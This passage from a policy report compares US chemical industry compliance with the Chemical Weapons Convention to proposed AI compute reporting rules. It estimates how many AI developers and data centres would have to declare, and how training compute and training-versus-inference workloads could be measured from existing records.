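The finding also doesn't resolve a warning about chemical samples. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, told the 1997 hearing about trial inspections at two industrial chemical plants. At one, analysts could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, they tested soil and water from outside the buildings and identified the product and some of the substances used to make it. Bailey added that traces of a sample remain in the testing instrument even after thorough cleaning. A company that wanted to keep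 the contaminated parts would have to buy them, at about $15,000 per inspection.

Inspectors had taken no samples at American industrial sites by February 2006, so the early inspections did not test Bailey's argument. By then BIS had arranged for government chemists to support the US escort teams if inspectors asked for a sample, and planned for "blinding" software that limits what the analysis can reveal.

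Companies also wanted stronger legal protection for confidential information. Four of the 18 respondents raised the issue when the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) proposed its rules in 1999. Three wanted the OPCW to treat all confidential information from inspections as "highly protected", the top of its three levels. BXA agreed to use that level for the more sensitive information and the middle level for the rest. It also put all its confidentiality rules in one place, as three respondents had asked, and said it would ask courts to seal warrant records containing company secrets.

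BXA refused to promise never to disclose a secret, because a judge could order it to disclose one. It also turned down a request for a single box that companies could tick to mark a form as confidential. The rules automatically treat certain entries as confidential, but a company must identify anything else it wants protected and explain why.

The leader of the US escort team, not the company, has the final say over what inspectors see. One respondent to a later revision of the rules wanted companies to have a formal right to be consulted first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replied that it already consulted companies as a courtesy but would not make this a requirement.

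In the first 18 months of inspections, US officials and OPCW teams disagreed several times about how much access the treaty required. According to BIS, they resolved these disputes by adding site tours and clarifying the boundaries between plants. Inspectors also became better at explaining why they needed to see something.

### The burden on small firms

Donald Rumsfeld argued that large firms cope better with regulation because of their staff and their representatives in Washington. Kevin Kearns, whose business group represented companies with about 100 to 800 employees, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that these companies were already struggling with paperwork from tax, environmental and safety agencies.

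Joseph Biden replied that the thresholds would protect small businesses, since few family firms made 200 tonnes of chemicals a year. That was a fair answer for unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs), but less so for Schedule 2 chemicals, whose threshold is usually one tonne and can be as low as one kilogram. Because the thresholds depend on tonnage rather than company size, a small ink maker with enough thiodiglycol fills in the same forms as a multinational.

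Rumsfeld was probably right about the relative burden. On the figures given earlier, a typical UDOC site spends about $700 a year on its declaration and its average share of inspection costs. For a company with one site and $10 million in annual sales, that is 0.007% of sales. For a company with ten sites and $10 billion in sales, the percentage is 100 times smaller. But even for the small company, the cost is minor in most years. In a year with an inspection, it might spend about 0.12% of its sales on the visit and lose the work of several key employees for a few days.

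Officials offered help instead of lighter rules. They set up a telephone line, ran seminars and visited plants that wanted to prepare for an inspection. BXA admitted in 1999 that it did not know how many small businesses would have to report. The current *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* gives no number either, only the statement that most US chemical plants are large businesses.

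Small companies may also have had less influence on the rules. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) did not name the respondents in its summary of the 18 responses in 1999. But the public file on its *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention; Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999), a related rule on exports, lists two large companies (Dow and Air Products) and two associations (the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) and a trade council) as the only commenters.

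### Bad publicity

Companies feared that their neighbours would be alarmed to learn that a local plant handled chemicals with a military use. An industry official told GAO that the worst case would be a small technical error leading to a headline that the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection.

Brock found no bad publicity for any of the first seven companies, although they handled the risk differently. One kept quiet about its inspection because local people had already objected to having the plant near their homes. Another told its community in advance, reasoning that hiding the inspection would do more damage. Federal agencies accepted either choice.

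These companies had hosted inspections for only about four months when GAO reported, so its finding is weak evidence about the longer term. But by February 2006, after 67 inspections, BIS reported that it had been able to demonstrate compliance at every site, so newspapers had no failed inspections to report up to then.

In 1999, one respondent worried that campaigners might use official lists of covered companies to stigmatise lawful production. The respondent asked BXA not to make such lists, or at least to remove companies that no longer had to declare. BXA said it needed some lists to meet treaty requirements, but would make as few as possible and update them. BIS does not publish the information companies submit in their declarations.

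### Unequal treatment and more UDOC inspections

Sterling Chemicals asked the Senate in 1997 whether the treaty would put American industry at a disadvantage against foreign companies under looser regulation. In 2006, BIS complained that when some governments declared late or not at all, the OPCW could choose plants to inspect only from countries that had complied, putting those countries at a competitive disadvantage.

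The missing declarations probably cost compliant companies little directly. If 5,000 sites are open to inspection and the OPCW visits 200 a year, each site can expect a visit every 25 years on average. If another 1,000 sites in other countries had been declared, the average would be every 30 years. At $11,928 per inspection, the missing declarations would cost each compliant site about $80 a year. They would also increase the risk to its secrets, which is harder to estimate in dollars.

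The United States pressed other OPCW members to adopt a plan to fix the problem. BIS also worked with Romania on a guide to carrying out the treaty. By February 2006, the guide had reached more than 113 member states, and 85% of members had submitted their first declaration, but only 35% had passed all the necessary laws. Late filing remains common, with 21 late declarations for 2024.

Inspections of UDOC plants increased partly in response to the same concern. BIS said in 2006 that the United States supported the increase because it would spread inspections across more countries. For American UDOC producers, the increase made the visits Johnson had feared more likely. BXA had told companies in 1999 that a second visit to a Schedule 3 site was unlikely within five to ten years because the treaty caps inspections in any one country. The same cap limits visits to UDOC plants.

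There is little sign that companies objected to the increase itself. According to BIS's summary of the comments on the rule it completed in 2006, none of the five respondents mentioned the increase.

BIS later gave UDOC producers a way to avoid some unnecessary inspections. For example, a plant might make 300 tonnes in 2024 but expect to make only 150 in 2025, which is below the threshold. The OPCW does not receive the plant's 2025 figures until about the end of March 2026, so inspectors could still select it early that year based on its 2024 output. If the plant files a "Change in Inspection Status" form in 2025, it can be left out of inspections for the first 90 days of 2026.

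The form may cost more than it saves. BIS estimates that it takes 5.1 hours to file, or $288 of staff time. If a site has a one-in-30 chance of an inspection each year, its chance in any 90 days is about one in 120, so the expected saving is roughly $100. Filing may take much less time than BIS estimates, and a company worried about its secrets may value avoiding an inspection at more than the money saved. Still, BIS counted only six of these forms in its latest figures.

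### Exemptions

The exemptions saved companies more than any of the new forms could, because a plant with nothing to declare does not face routine inspection either. Some came from public comments and others from officials:

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Exemptions for polymers and refinery products | Officials had announced them by April 1997 |
| Exemption for UDOCs in food production | BXA added it in 1999 while refusing a wider exemption that four respondents wanted |
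| 30% rule for Schedule 2 mixtures | One respondent in 1999 |
| 0.5% rule for traces of Schedule 1 chemicals | Four respondents in 1999 |
| Online filing | The Commerce Department promised in 1997 to seek it |
| "No Changes" form | BIS proposed it in 2004 |
| "Change in Inspection Status" form | BIS introduced it |
| Smaller escort teams | BIS planned them in 2006 |

BIS may have been responding to private requests in some of these cases, since it regularly meets companies at seminars and conferences.

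A chemical reaction can unintentionally produce a tiny amount of a Schedule 1 chemical as an impurity. At one part per million, 1,000 tonnes of product would contain a kilogram of it, ten times the declaration threshold. Four respondents objected to having to find and measure such traces in complex products and waste. BXA agreed not to count unavoidable by-products and impurities that made up less than 0.5% of the mixture. It reasoned that the traces posed no threat, and that counting them would subject unrelated industries to inspections designed for deliberate producers.

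BXA first proposed that companies could ignore a mixture they processed if it contained less than 30% of a Schedule 2 chemical, but set the limit at 10% for mixtures they produced, consumed, imported or exported. A factory that blended a solvent containing 20% thiodiglycol would have been exempt, while a company importing the same solvent might have had to report it. One respondent said this would cause legal problems and put American companies at a disadvantage, because other major chemical-producing countries used 30% for all these activities. BXA then adopted the 30% limit for every activity.

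UDOC producers got less relief. BXA refused to exempt low concentrations of UDOCs, although four respondents pointed out that Schedule 3 chemicals, which are more dangerous, did not count in mixtures containing less than 80% of them. BXA did exempt UDOCs that form as ingredients, by-products or impurities in making food for people or animals. Congress had already exempted by-products that end up in a plant's waste and are not collected for use or sale, which helped industries such as pulp and paper.

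The exemptions for polymers and refineries removed much larger industries from the rules. They also met the objections of some of the treaty's critics, including the oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock. BXA did not know how many companies any of these exemptions covered, so the savings from each one are unknown.

### Simpler filing

Companies won several smaller changes to the forms and deadlines. After the nine-company field test, BXA stopped asking for customs tariff codes, accepted photocopies of most pages and wrote clearer definitions. It had considered giving companies 30 days to file their first declarations, but allowed 90 after industry representatives said they needed the time. BXA refused one respondent's request for 150 days because the United States had promised the OPCW that it would submit its declarations as soon as possible.

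BXA also compromised on how much notice a company must give the government before starting certain additional production at a Schedule 2 or 3 plant. BXA had proposed 21 days, one respondent wanted 10, and the final figure was 15. The company does not have to wait for permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in 2006 that the "No Changes" form for UDOC producers would save the whole industry 15 hours a year, worth $571.50. The same set of rules gave BIS explicit authority to ask companies for information to check their compliance, which it expected to take 85 hours a year. The rules also required companies to amend their declarations after an inspection found errors, which BIS estimated would take 112 hours. By BIS's figures, the three changes together added a net 182 hours.

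Online filing probably helped more, though BIS never measured the saving. Smaller escort teams mainly reduced the government's costs, but also gave plants fewer officials to host.

### Why the main trade association supported the treaty

CMA shared many of the early worries about protecting secrets. Its president, Frederick Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that protecting confidential information had been the industry's top priority in the negotiations, and that CMA believed it had succeeded. CMA had repeatedly tested the inspection and record-keeping procedures at real plants.

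Webber also said the industry had a special responsibility to stop others from turning its products into weapons. American companies already worked under what he called the world's toughest export controls, and the treaty would hold other countries to similar standards. He was angry at suggestions that CMA supported the treaty in order to sell dangerous chemicals to hostile governments.

There was also a commercial reason. Treaty members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since 29 April 2000 they have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member require a certificate from its government stating how the buyer will use them, as the Bureau of Export Administration explained in its export rule. If the United States had stayed out, its main trading partners would have had to apply these restrictions to American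 companies. The United States had insisted on such penalties during the negotiations.

CMA estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in trade was at risk. At a 5% profit margin, losing the lower amount would have cost companies $25 million a year in profit, about ten times what BXA later expected declarations and inspections to cost all of American industry.

But the threatened trade was small compared with total US chemical exports, which were worth about $60 billion a year. Even CMA's higher figure, which included imports, equalled only 1% of that total. CMA's estimate is too small to support BIS's claim, in its 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, that trade restrictions would "effectively shut the U.S. industry out of international trade in chemicals". Companies trading Schedule 2 chemicals had the most to lose,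 while a UDOC producer like Dixie could expect little direct benefit.

### Few complaints since

Eighteen respondents sent comments to BXA in 1999, and five commented on the changes BIS proposed in 2004. No one commented on the later paperwork renewals that have published results, including the one in 2025.

The five later respondents mostly wanted clarification of how long a former owner must keep records, how quickly a company must answer questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and how the rules protected technology under military export controls. According to BIS, none complained about the cost of declarations or inspections. One wanted companies to be able to consent to inspections in advance, but BIS refused because it read the law as requiring separate consent for each inspection. Another reported two typing errors, one of them mistakenly.

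This suggests that companies which stayed under the rules had come to accept them. The lack of any comments in later years is weaker evidence of that. A proposed rule can change what a company has to do, but a paperwork renewal normally continues existing forms, and the government asks mainly how many hours they take to complete. A company worried about trade secrets would have little reason to comment on a renewal.

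The American Chemistry Council, formerly CMA, recently published a list of costly regulations that omits the CWC rules. But the list covers newer rules, so the omission does not show that the council considers the CWC rules cheap to follow.

BIS also asks each year whether the treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are harming chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. It uses the replies to prepare a certification to Congress, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which described the 2022 inquiry. The question does not cover UDOC producers, who file most declarations, or users of Schedule 2 chemicals, who face the longest routine inspections of any American companies.

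These sources would not show whether a company gave up a chemical to avoid the rules. BIS reported in 2006 that declared activity with Schedule 2 chemicals had declined since 1999, while the number of sites in the other classes had stayed roughly the same. It did not explain the decline, but companies may have stopped using the chemicals for ordinary commercial reasons, or some may have decided that the chemicals were not worth the inspections.

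## How many AI companies and data centres would have to declare?

The CWC covers thousands of chemical plants, most of which do a few hours of paperwork a year. The thresholds that governments have proposed or adopted for AI cover far fewer companies. By mid-2025, about a dozen developers worldwide had trained a model above the European Union's threshold. The number of data centres is harder to establish. Researchers have identified about 100 very large ones, but a rule that also covered small groups of AI chips could apply to at least as many sites as the CWC.

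### What companies would report

Under most proposals, companies that train the largest AI models or run the largest computing sites would report regularly to a national or international body. The thresholds are set in calculations or chips instead of tonnes of chemicals. For a model, the usual measure is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, which roughly indicates its capability.

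BIS published a draft of such a rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Each quarter, these companies would have had to email BIS about these activities and any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, for example about how they protected their models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. The companies would have had 30 days to answer.

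A company with no changes could have sent a short notice, much like a chemical producer's "No Changes" form. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to send seven such notices, over nearly two years, before it could stop filing. The draft carried out an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Two proposals for international agreements draw directly on the CWC. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) models its proposed regime on the OPCW's system. The regime would collect telemetry from chips and usage logs from cloud providers, with each log tied to a customer whose identity the provider had checked. Auditors would visit major data centres, and governments could request challenge inspections of suspect sites.

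*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would go much further. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each government would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and updating the register at least every 90 days. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, governments would have to report all of its code and data. By comparison, an American UDOC producer does not have to name its chemicals.

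Some existing laws require less. Developers must notify the European Commission of models with "high-impact capabilities", and EU law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them (Quinn Emanuel, *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has a separate category for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It does not cover companies that only host or use other firms' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it excludes data-centre operators that train no models of their own.

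### About a dozen developers

By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and computing, had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Judging by the models' names, they came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the other nine made one or two each. All 12 developers are headquartered in the United States, China, France or Saudi Arabia, whereas 90 countries declared chemical industry activity to the OPCW for 2024.

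Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list, and many of its figures are rough because developers often do not publish how much computing they used. Only two listed models had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cut the number of known declarants at that time from 12 to two. In 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to declare, including those that would declare only a computing cluster.

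### Few owners, many sites

Counting sites gives much larger numbers. Hyperscalers operated 1,297 large data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 (Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, 2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 58% of the capacity, followed by Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple and ByteDance (CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*). If the top three also owned 58% of the sites, they would have about 750. But many of these sites do ordinary cloud computing and might have few AI chips to declare.

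The best public list of sites built around AI chips has 99 entries. Epoch AI compiles it from satellite images, building permits and company statements. The cut-off for inclusion is roughly 100 megawatts (MW) of power for computing once the site is complete, and lower outside the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

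Many of the 99 sites would probably have exceeded BIS's threshold for clusters, which was 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format and twice as many in an 8-bit format. The draft did not specify a format, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s or about 50,000. At the three sites with the most power, that much computing takes between 40 and 130 MW. The average site has about 159 MW, though a site counts as one cluster under the draft only if fast enough connections link its chips.

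The same activity could also produce two declarations. A chemical plant's operator normally knows what the plant makes, but a data centre's owner often rents it to someone else. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Complete declarations might require the chip count from the owner and the training details from the tenant.

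Smaller cloud firms that rent out AI chips are the hardest group to count, but they can't be ignored. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest buyers among the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The rest came from AI developers, Chinese companies, smaller clouds and others.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) includes smaller systems. It lists more than 500 that started up with at least 1% of the then-leading system's performance, and estimates that these made up 10–20% of existing capacity. If the missing systems were of similar size, the total would be 2,500 to 5,000. This is a rough guide because some of the 500 may have closed, and the missing systems may be smaller and more numerous.

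The table compares these counts with the CWC's. A dash means that a reliable count is hard to find.

| Who would declare | Companies | Models or sites | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CWC** | | | |
| Declared plant sites, worldwide | – | over 5,000 sites | 2014 |
| Declared plant sites, United States | – | about 640 sites | 2006 |
| Full declarations, Britain | up to 76 organisations | – | 2025 |
| **AI developers** | | | |
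| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | at least 2 | at least 2 models | mid-2025 |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 12 | 33 models | mid-2025 |
| Models above 10²³ FLOP | – | at least 324 models | May 2025 |
| **Computing sites** | | | |
| Known AI data centres, mostly 100 MW or more when complete | – | 99 sites | late 2026 |
| Hyperscale data centres of all kinds | 9 largest owners named | 1,297 sites | late 2025 |
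| AI supercomputers with at least 1% of the leader's performance | – | over 500 known, perhaps 2,500 to 5,000 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Clusters above 16 H100s | – | – | – |

### How the threshold changes the count

A fixed threshold covers more companies over time, because developers keep spending more on training and chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, in its median estimate. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth of the size of the largest run in about 18 months.

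Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column below roughly converts these counts into numbers of companies, assuming 2.75 models per developer, as in the mid-2025 list.

| Scenario | Models by start of 2027 | Models by 2030 | Companies by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | about 22 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | about 85 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | about 192 |

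The number of companies could be much lower if the leading developers release most of the new models. Even the highest figure is well below the number of declared chemical sites in the United States alone.

Regulators could keep the list short by raising the threshold. The executive order behind BIS's draft told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds over time. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission has not committed to changing its threshold, which dates from 2023, although experts and EU governments have urged it to. Bertuzzi also reported that tens more models could cross that threshold within months.

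But a higher threshold also misses more of the capable models that take relatively little computing to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the leading ones, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. That is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of BIS's. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a regulator who wants to keep tracking a given ability has to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered at least 324 models in May 2025, about ten times as many as the EU's.

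In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked BIS to use a model's performance instead. This would cover capable models that needed little computing to train, and could exempt large but harmless ones. But it would make planning harder for companies, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. A developer can estimate the computing in advance, as a chemical plant can forecast its tonnage.

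The number of sites depends even more on the threshold. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many. Their threshold is at least 3,000 times lower than BIS's. They expect governments to find sites with 10,000 or more chips fairly easily, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. They also discuss starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and extending the rule to smaller ones in stages.

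Leaving out small clusters is also risky because developers are getting better at spreading training across many of them, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) warns. A chip rule that counted each cluster separately would have the same gap as BXA's plant-by-plant thresholds, and the clusters could be in different countries.

### Why a short list would help

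Setting up a reporting system costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so small chemical firms had more reason to complain. BIS expected its AI rule to apply only to "well-resourced technology companies" and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if there were 15. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work. But even at ten times as many hours and $300 an hour, each company would pay about $1 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in sales, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

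New York's revenue test has no equivalent in the CWC, whose thresholds don't depend on a company's size. Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a transparency report if they train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, though few small firms could afford to do so.

Under high thresholds, other companies also avoid the work of finding out whether they are covered. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took about a third of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company would probably know if it had spent more than that, whereas chemical manufacturers often find it harder to tell whether they are covered.

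A regulator with 15 declarants can also know each of them. In January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning the largest models. Senator Helms said most chemical companies never answered the survey officials sent them in the 1990s. Large data centres are also easy to spot in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, so officials could check declarations against the images. They could not check a chemical plant's yearly output of one product that way.

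The number of companies that would have to declare may stay small even as they build more data centres. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* forecasts that hyperscalers will hold 67% of capacity by 2031.

### Why it would also raise the stakes

If the list of AI sites were short, inspectors could visit each one much more often than they visit each chemical site. An AI agency that made 200 inspections a year, as the OPCW does in industry, could visit each of the 99 known AI data centres twice a year, or each of the 1,297 hyperscale sites about every six and a half years. The average cost of chemical inspections is low because each site is inspected only about once every 25 years, so the average for AI would not be as low. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first.

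Each company's secrets would also be worth more. Like Dixie Chemical, a frontier developer depends on methods it worked out itself. BIS's draft would have required developers to reveal plans up to six months ahead, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require them to hand over their training code. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan.

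Publishing only totals would do little to keep a company's data confidential when so few companies contribute to each total. Britain's only Schedule 1 declarant is easy to identify, and a national total for AI training in France or Saudi Arabia might likewise cover a single company.

The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s. A 1% error in its declaration would amount to 14,750 H100s, enough for about 870 clusters just above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The figures can also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI put the site's electrical capacity at about 946 MW in early November 2026 and at 1,246 MW in a later version of its list, though part of the increase may reflect better information rather than new capacity.

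The small-business objection would apply again if governments lowered the thresholds far enough. ITIF argued that even BIS's draft could burden open-source AI projects, which often have no clear owner to do the reporting. A limit of 16 H100s could cover university laboratories and start-ups with a few servers. Under the draft treaty, their governments would need them to submit an updated chip inventory every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

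## Would the records AI companies already keep make declarations cheap?

AI companies' existing records would make some parts of a declaration cheap to prepare. A data-centre operator can look up how many chips it has and where they are. Working out the size and purpose of a training run takes more effort, because someone has to decide which computing jobs belong to it. But inspections may cost more than declarations. In an example below with 20 companies and 200 sites, inspections take more staff time unless each declaration takes at least 42 hours.

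### What operators already record

Companies that run large data centres keep detailed records for their own purposes. They keep an inventory of their chips for maintenance and accounting. Scheduling software logs which job ran on which chips and for how long. The chips also produce telemetry, which is automatically recorded data about their operation, such as how busy they are and how much power they draw. Engineers monitor network traffic to find faults, and meters record the site's electricity use. Cloud companies log each customer's hours for billing.

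The table matches these records to five items that a declaration might include.

| Item | Main records | What staff still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Chip inventory, electricity accounts | Which linked buildings count as one site |
| Chip count | Chip inventory | Whether to include spare, faulty and rented chips |
| Total computing power | Chip inventory, manufacturers' data sheets | Which number format to use |
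| Size of a training run | Job schedules, chip telemetry | Which jobs and stages of training to add together |
| Purpose | Job schedules, network traffic, power readings, billing | Whether the work is training, and what the model is for |

The first three items require few decisions, and most of those only have to be made once. For example, BIS's 2024 draft in the Federal Register counted machines as one cluster only if network links faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them. An operator with two halls of chips would have to check the speed of the link between them, much as a chemical company has to work out where one plant ends and another begins, but it wouldn't have to check again unless the network changed.

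The choice of number format can matter more, since BIS's cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s or about 100,000 depending on the format. A regulator could settle this for every company by specifying the format in one sentence of the rules.

### How large was the training run?

In a report for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple formula for the size of a training run:

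Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 H100s for 100 days, using a 16-bit format. It knows the first three numbers from its inventory, the data sheet and the job schedule. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed, which gives a wide range of results:

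| Share of peak speed | Training compute | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| 60% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |

The company therefore has to measure the share it achieved. Engineers do this by comparing how much data the model processed per second with the most the hardware could have handled. The standard utilisation reading from a chip isn't enough, because it shows only how much of the time the chip was busy, and a busy chip may still run far below its peak speed. Developers have good commercial reasons to track the share they achieve, since it shows how much of an expensive cluster they are wasting.

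Next, staff have to find all the jobs that made up the run. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. That would mean about 4,800 failures in 100 days. If the scheduling software logs each restart as a new job, one training run appears as thousands of entries, mixed in with tests and abandoned experiments. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead of a log for every chip.

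Staff also have to know which stages of training count toward the total. Developers usually pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then refine it in later stages. The EU's total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. BIS's draft defined training to include fine-tuning but left open whether companies should add the stages together.

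The answer could decide whether a company has to report. DeepSeek used about 20% of its computing for DeepSeek-R1 on the later stages. If the 100-day run above achieved 40% of peak speed, it would use 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that run covered only pre-training and the developer divided its computing as DeepSeek did, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A second method avoids the chip logs altogether:

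Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. The simpler calculation takes minutes, but it requires the model's size and the amount of training data, which developers may want to keep secret.

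Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex with two methods for estimating training compute. Companies may use either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must keep a record of how they calculated it, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The 30% margin is stricter than the declaration for unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs), whose middle box covers 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but much looser than the material balance at a Schedule 2 site, where staff may have to explain a single missing tonne.

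Declaring a run before it starts adds some work. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* says developers should estimate a large run's total training compute before it begins and notify the Commission if they expect to cross the threshold. The run has produced no telemetry yet, so the company has to rely on its plans, as a Schedule 2 plant does when it forecasts next year's production. Those plans are probably good, because a company has to reserve 25,000 chips before it can use them for 100 days.

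### Training or inference?

A rule about training also requires someone to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions). A developer normally knows which of its jobs are training, but a cloud operator or inspector who can see only the chips' behaviour finds it harder to tell.

Recent experiments suggest that a chip's activity can reveal what kind of work it is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters on Nvidia chips once a second, without adding overhead, and distinguished training from other work with about 98% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. At 98% accuracy, a cloud operator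 that checked 10,000 jobs would misclassify about 200 of them, so staff would have to follow up on the important ones.

Training and inference also show some differences in power use across whole sites. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity spare at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. But a site's electricity meter records only the total, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out that a data centre rarely runs one job at a time, so that total combines large training runs, smaller ones and fine-tuning.

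The same chips may switch between training and inference. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand* (2026) models a data centre where inference gets priority and training jobs use whatever chips are left. The operator of such a site would need the job schedule to divide its electricity bill between the two. In *Information is Power* (2026), ARI, a Washington advocacy group, calls on Congress to require data centres to report their electricity use for training and inference separately.

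Some computing is both inference and training. A developer may have a model write millions of answers and then train it on the best ones. Writing the answers is inference, but the EU's total includes computing used to generate synthetic data for training. A chip monitor could correctly label those jobs as inference, and a company that relied on the label would declare too little computing. Erben and colleagues warn that the boundary between training and deployment is "rapidly dissolving", so this problem will probably become more common.

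### What a cloud operator cannot see

A cloud operator knows who its customers are, which chips they rent and for how long. According to *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, encryption and confidentiality promises normally keep it from seeing their code or data, and a law that forced it to look would raise constitutional questions. Erben and colleagues think cloud companies may resist checks that could expose their customers' information.

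The operator can still calculate, from its billing records alone, the most computing that a customer could have done. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days cannot exceed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 16-bit format, or about twice that in an 8-bit one. Both limits are below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the operator can rule out a run above that size on those chips.

For larger customers, the operator could look for signs of training without reading any code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady use near their top speed, and the pattern of communication between them. The number format is less helpful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes training's supposed need for a more precise format than inference as too unreliable a sign, since developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats.

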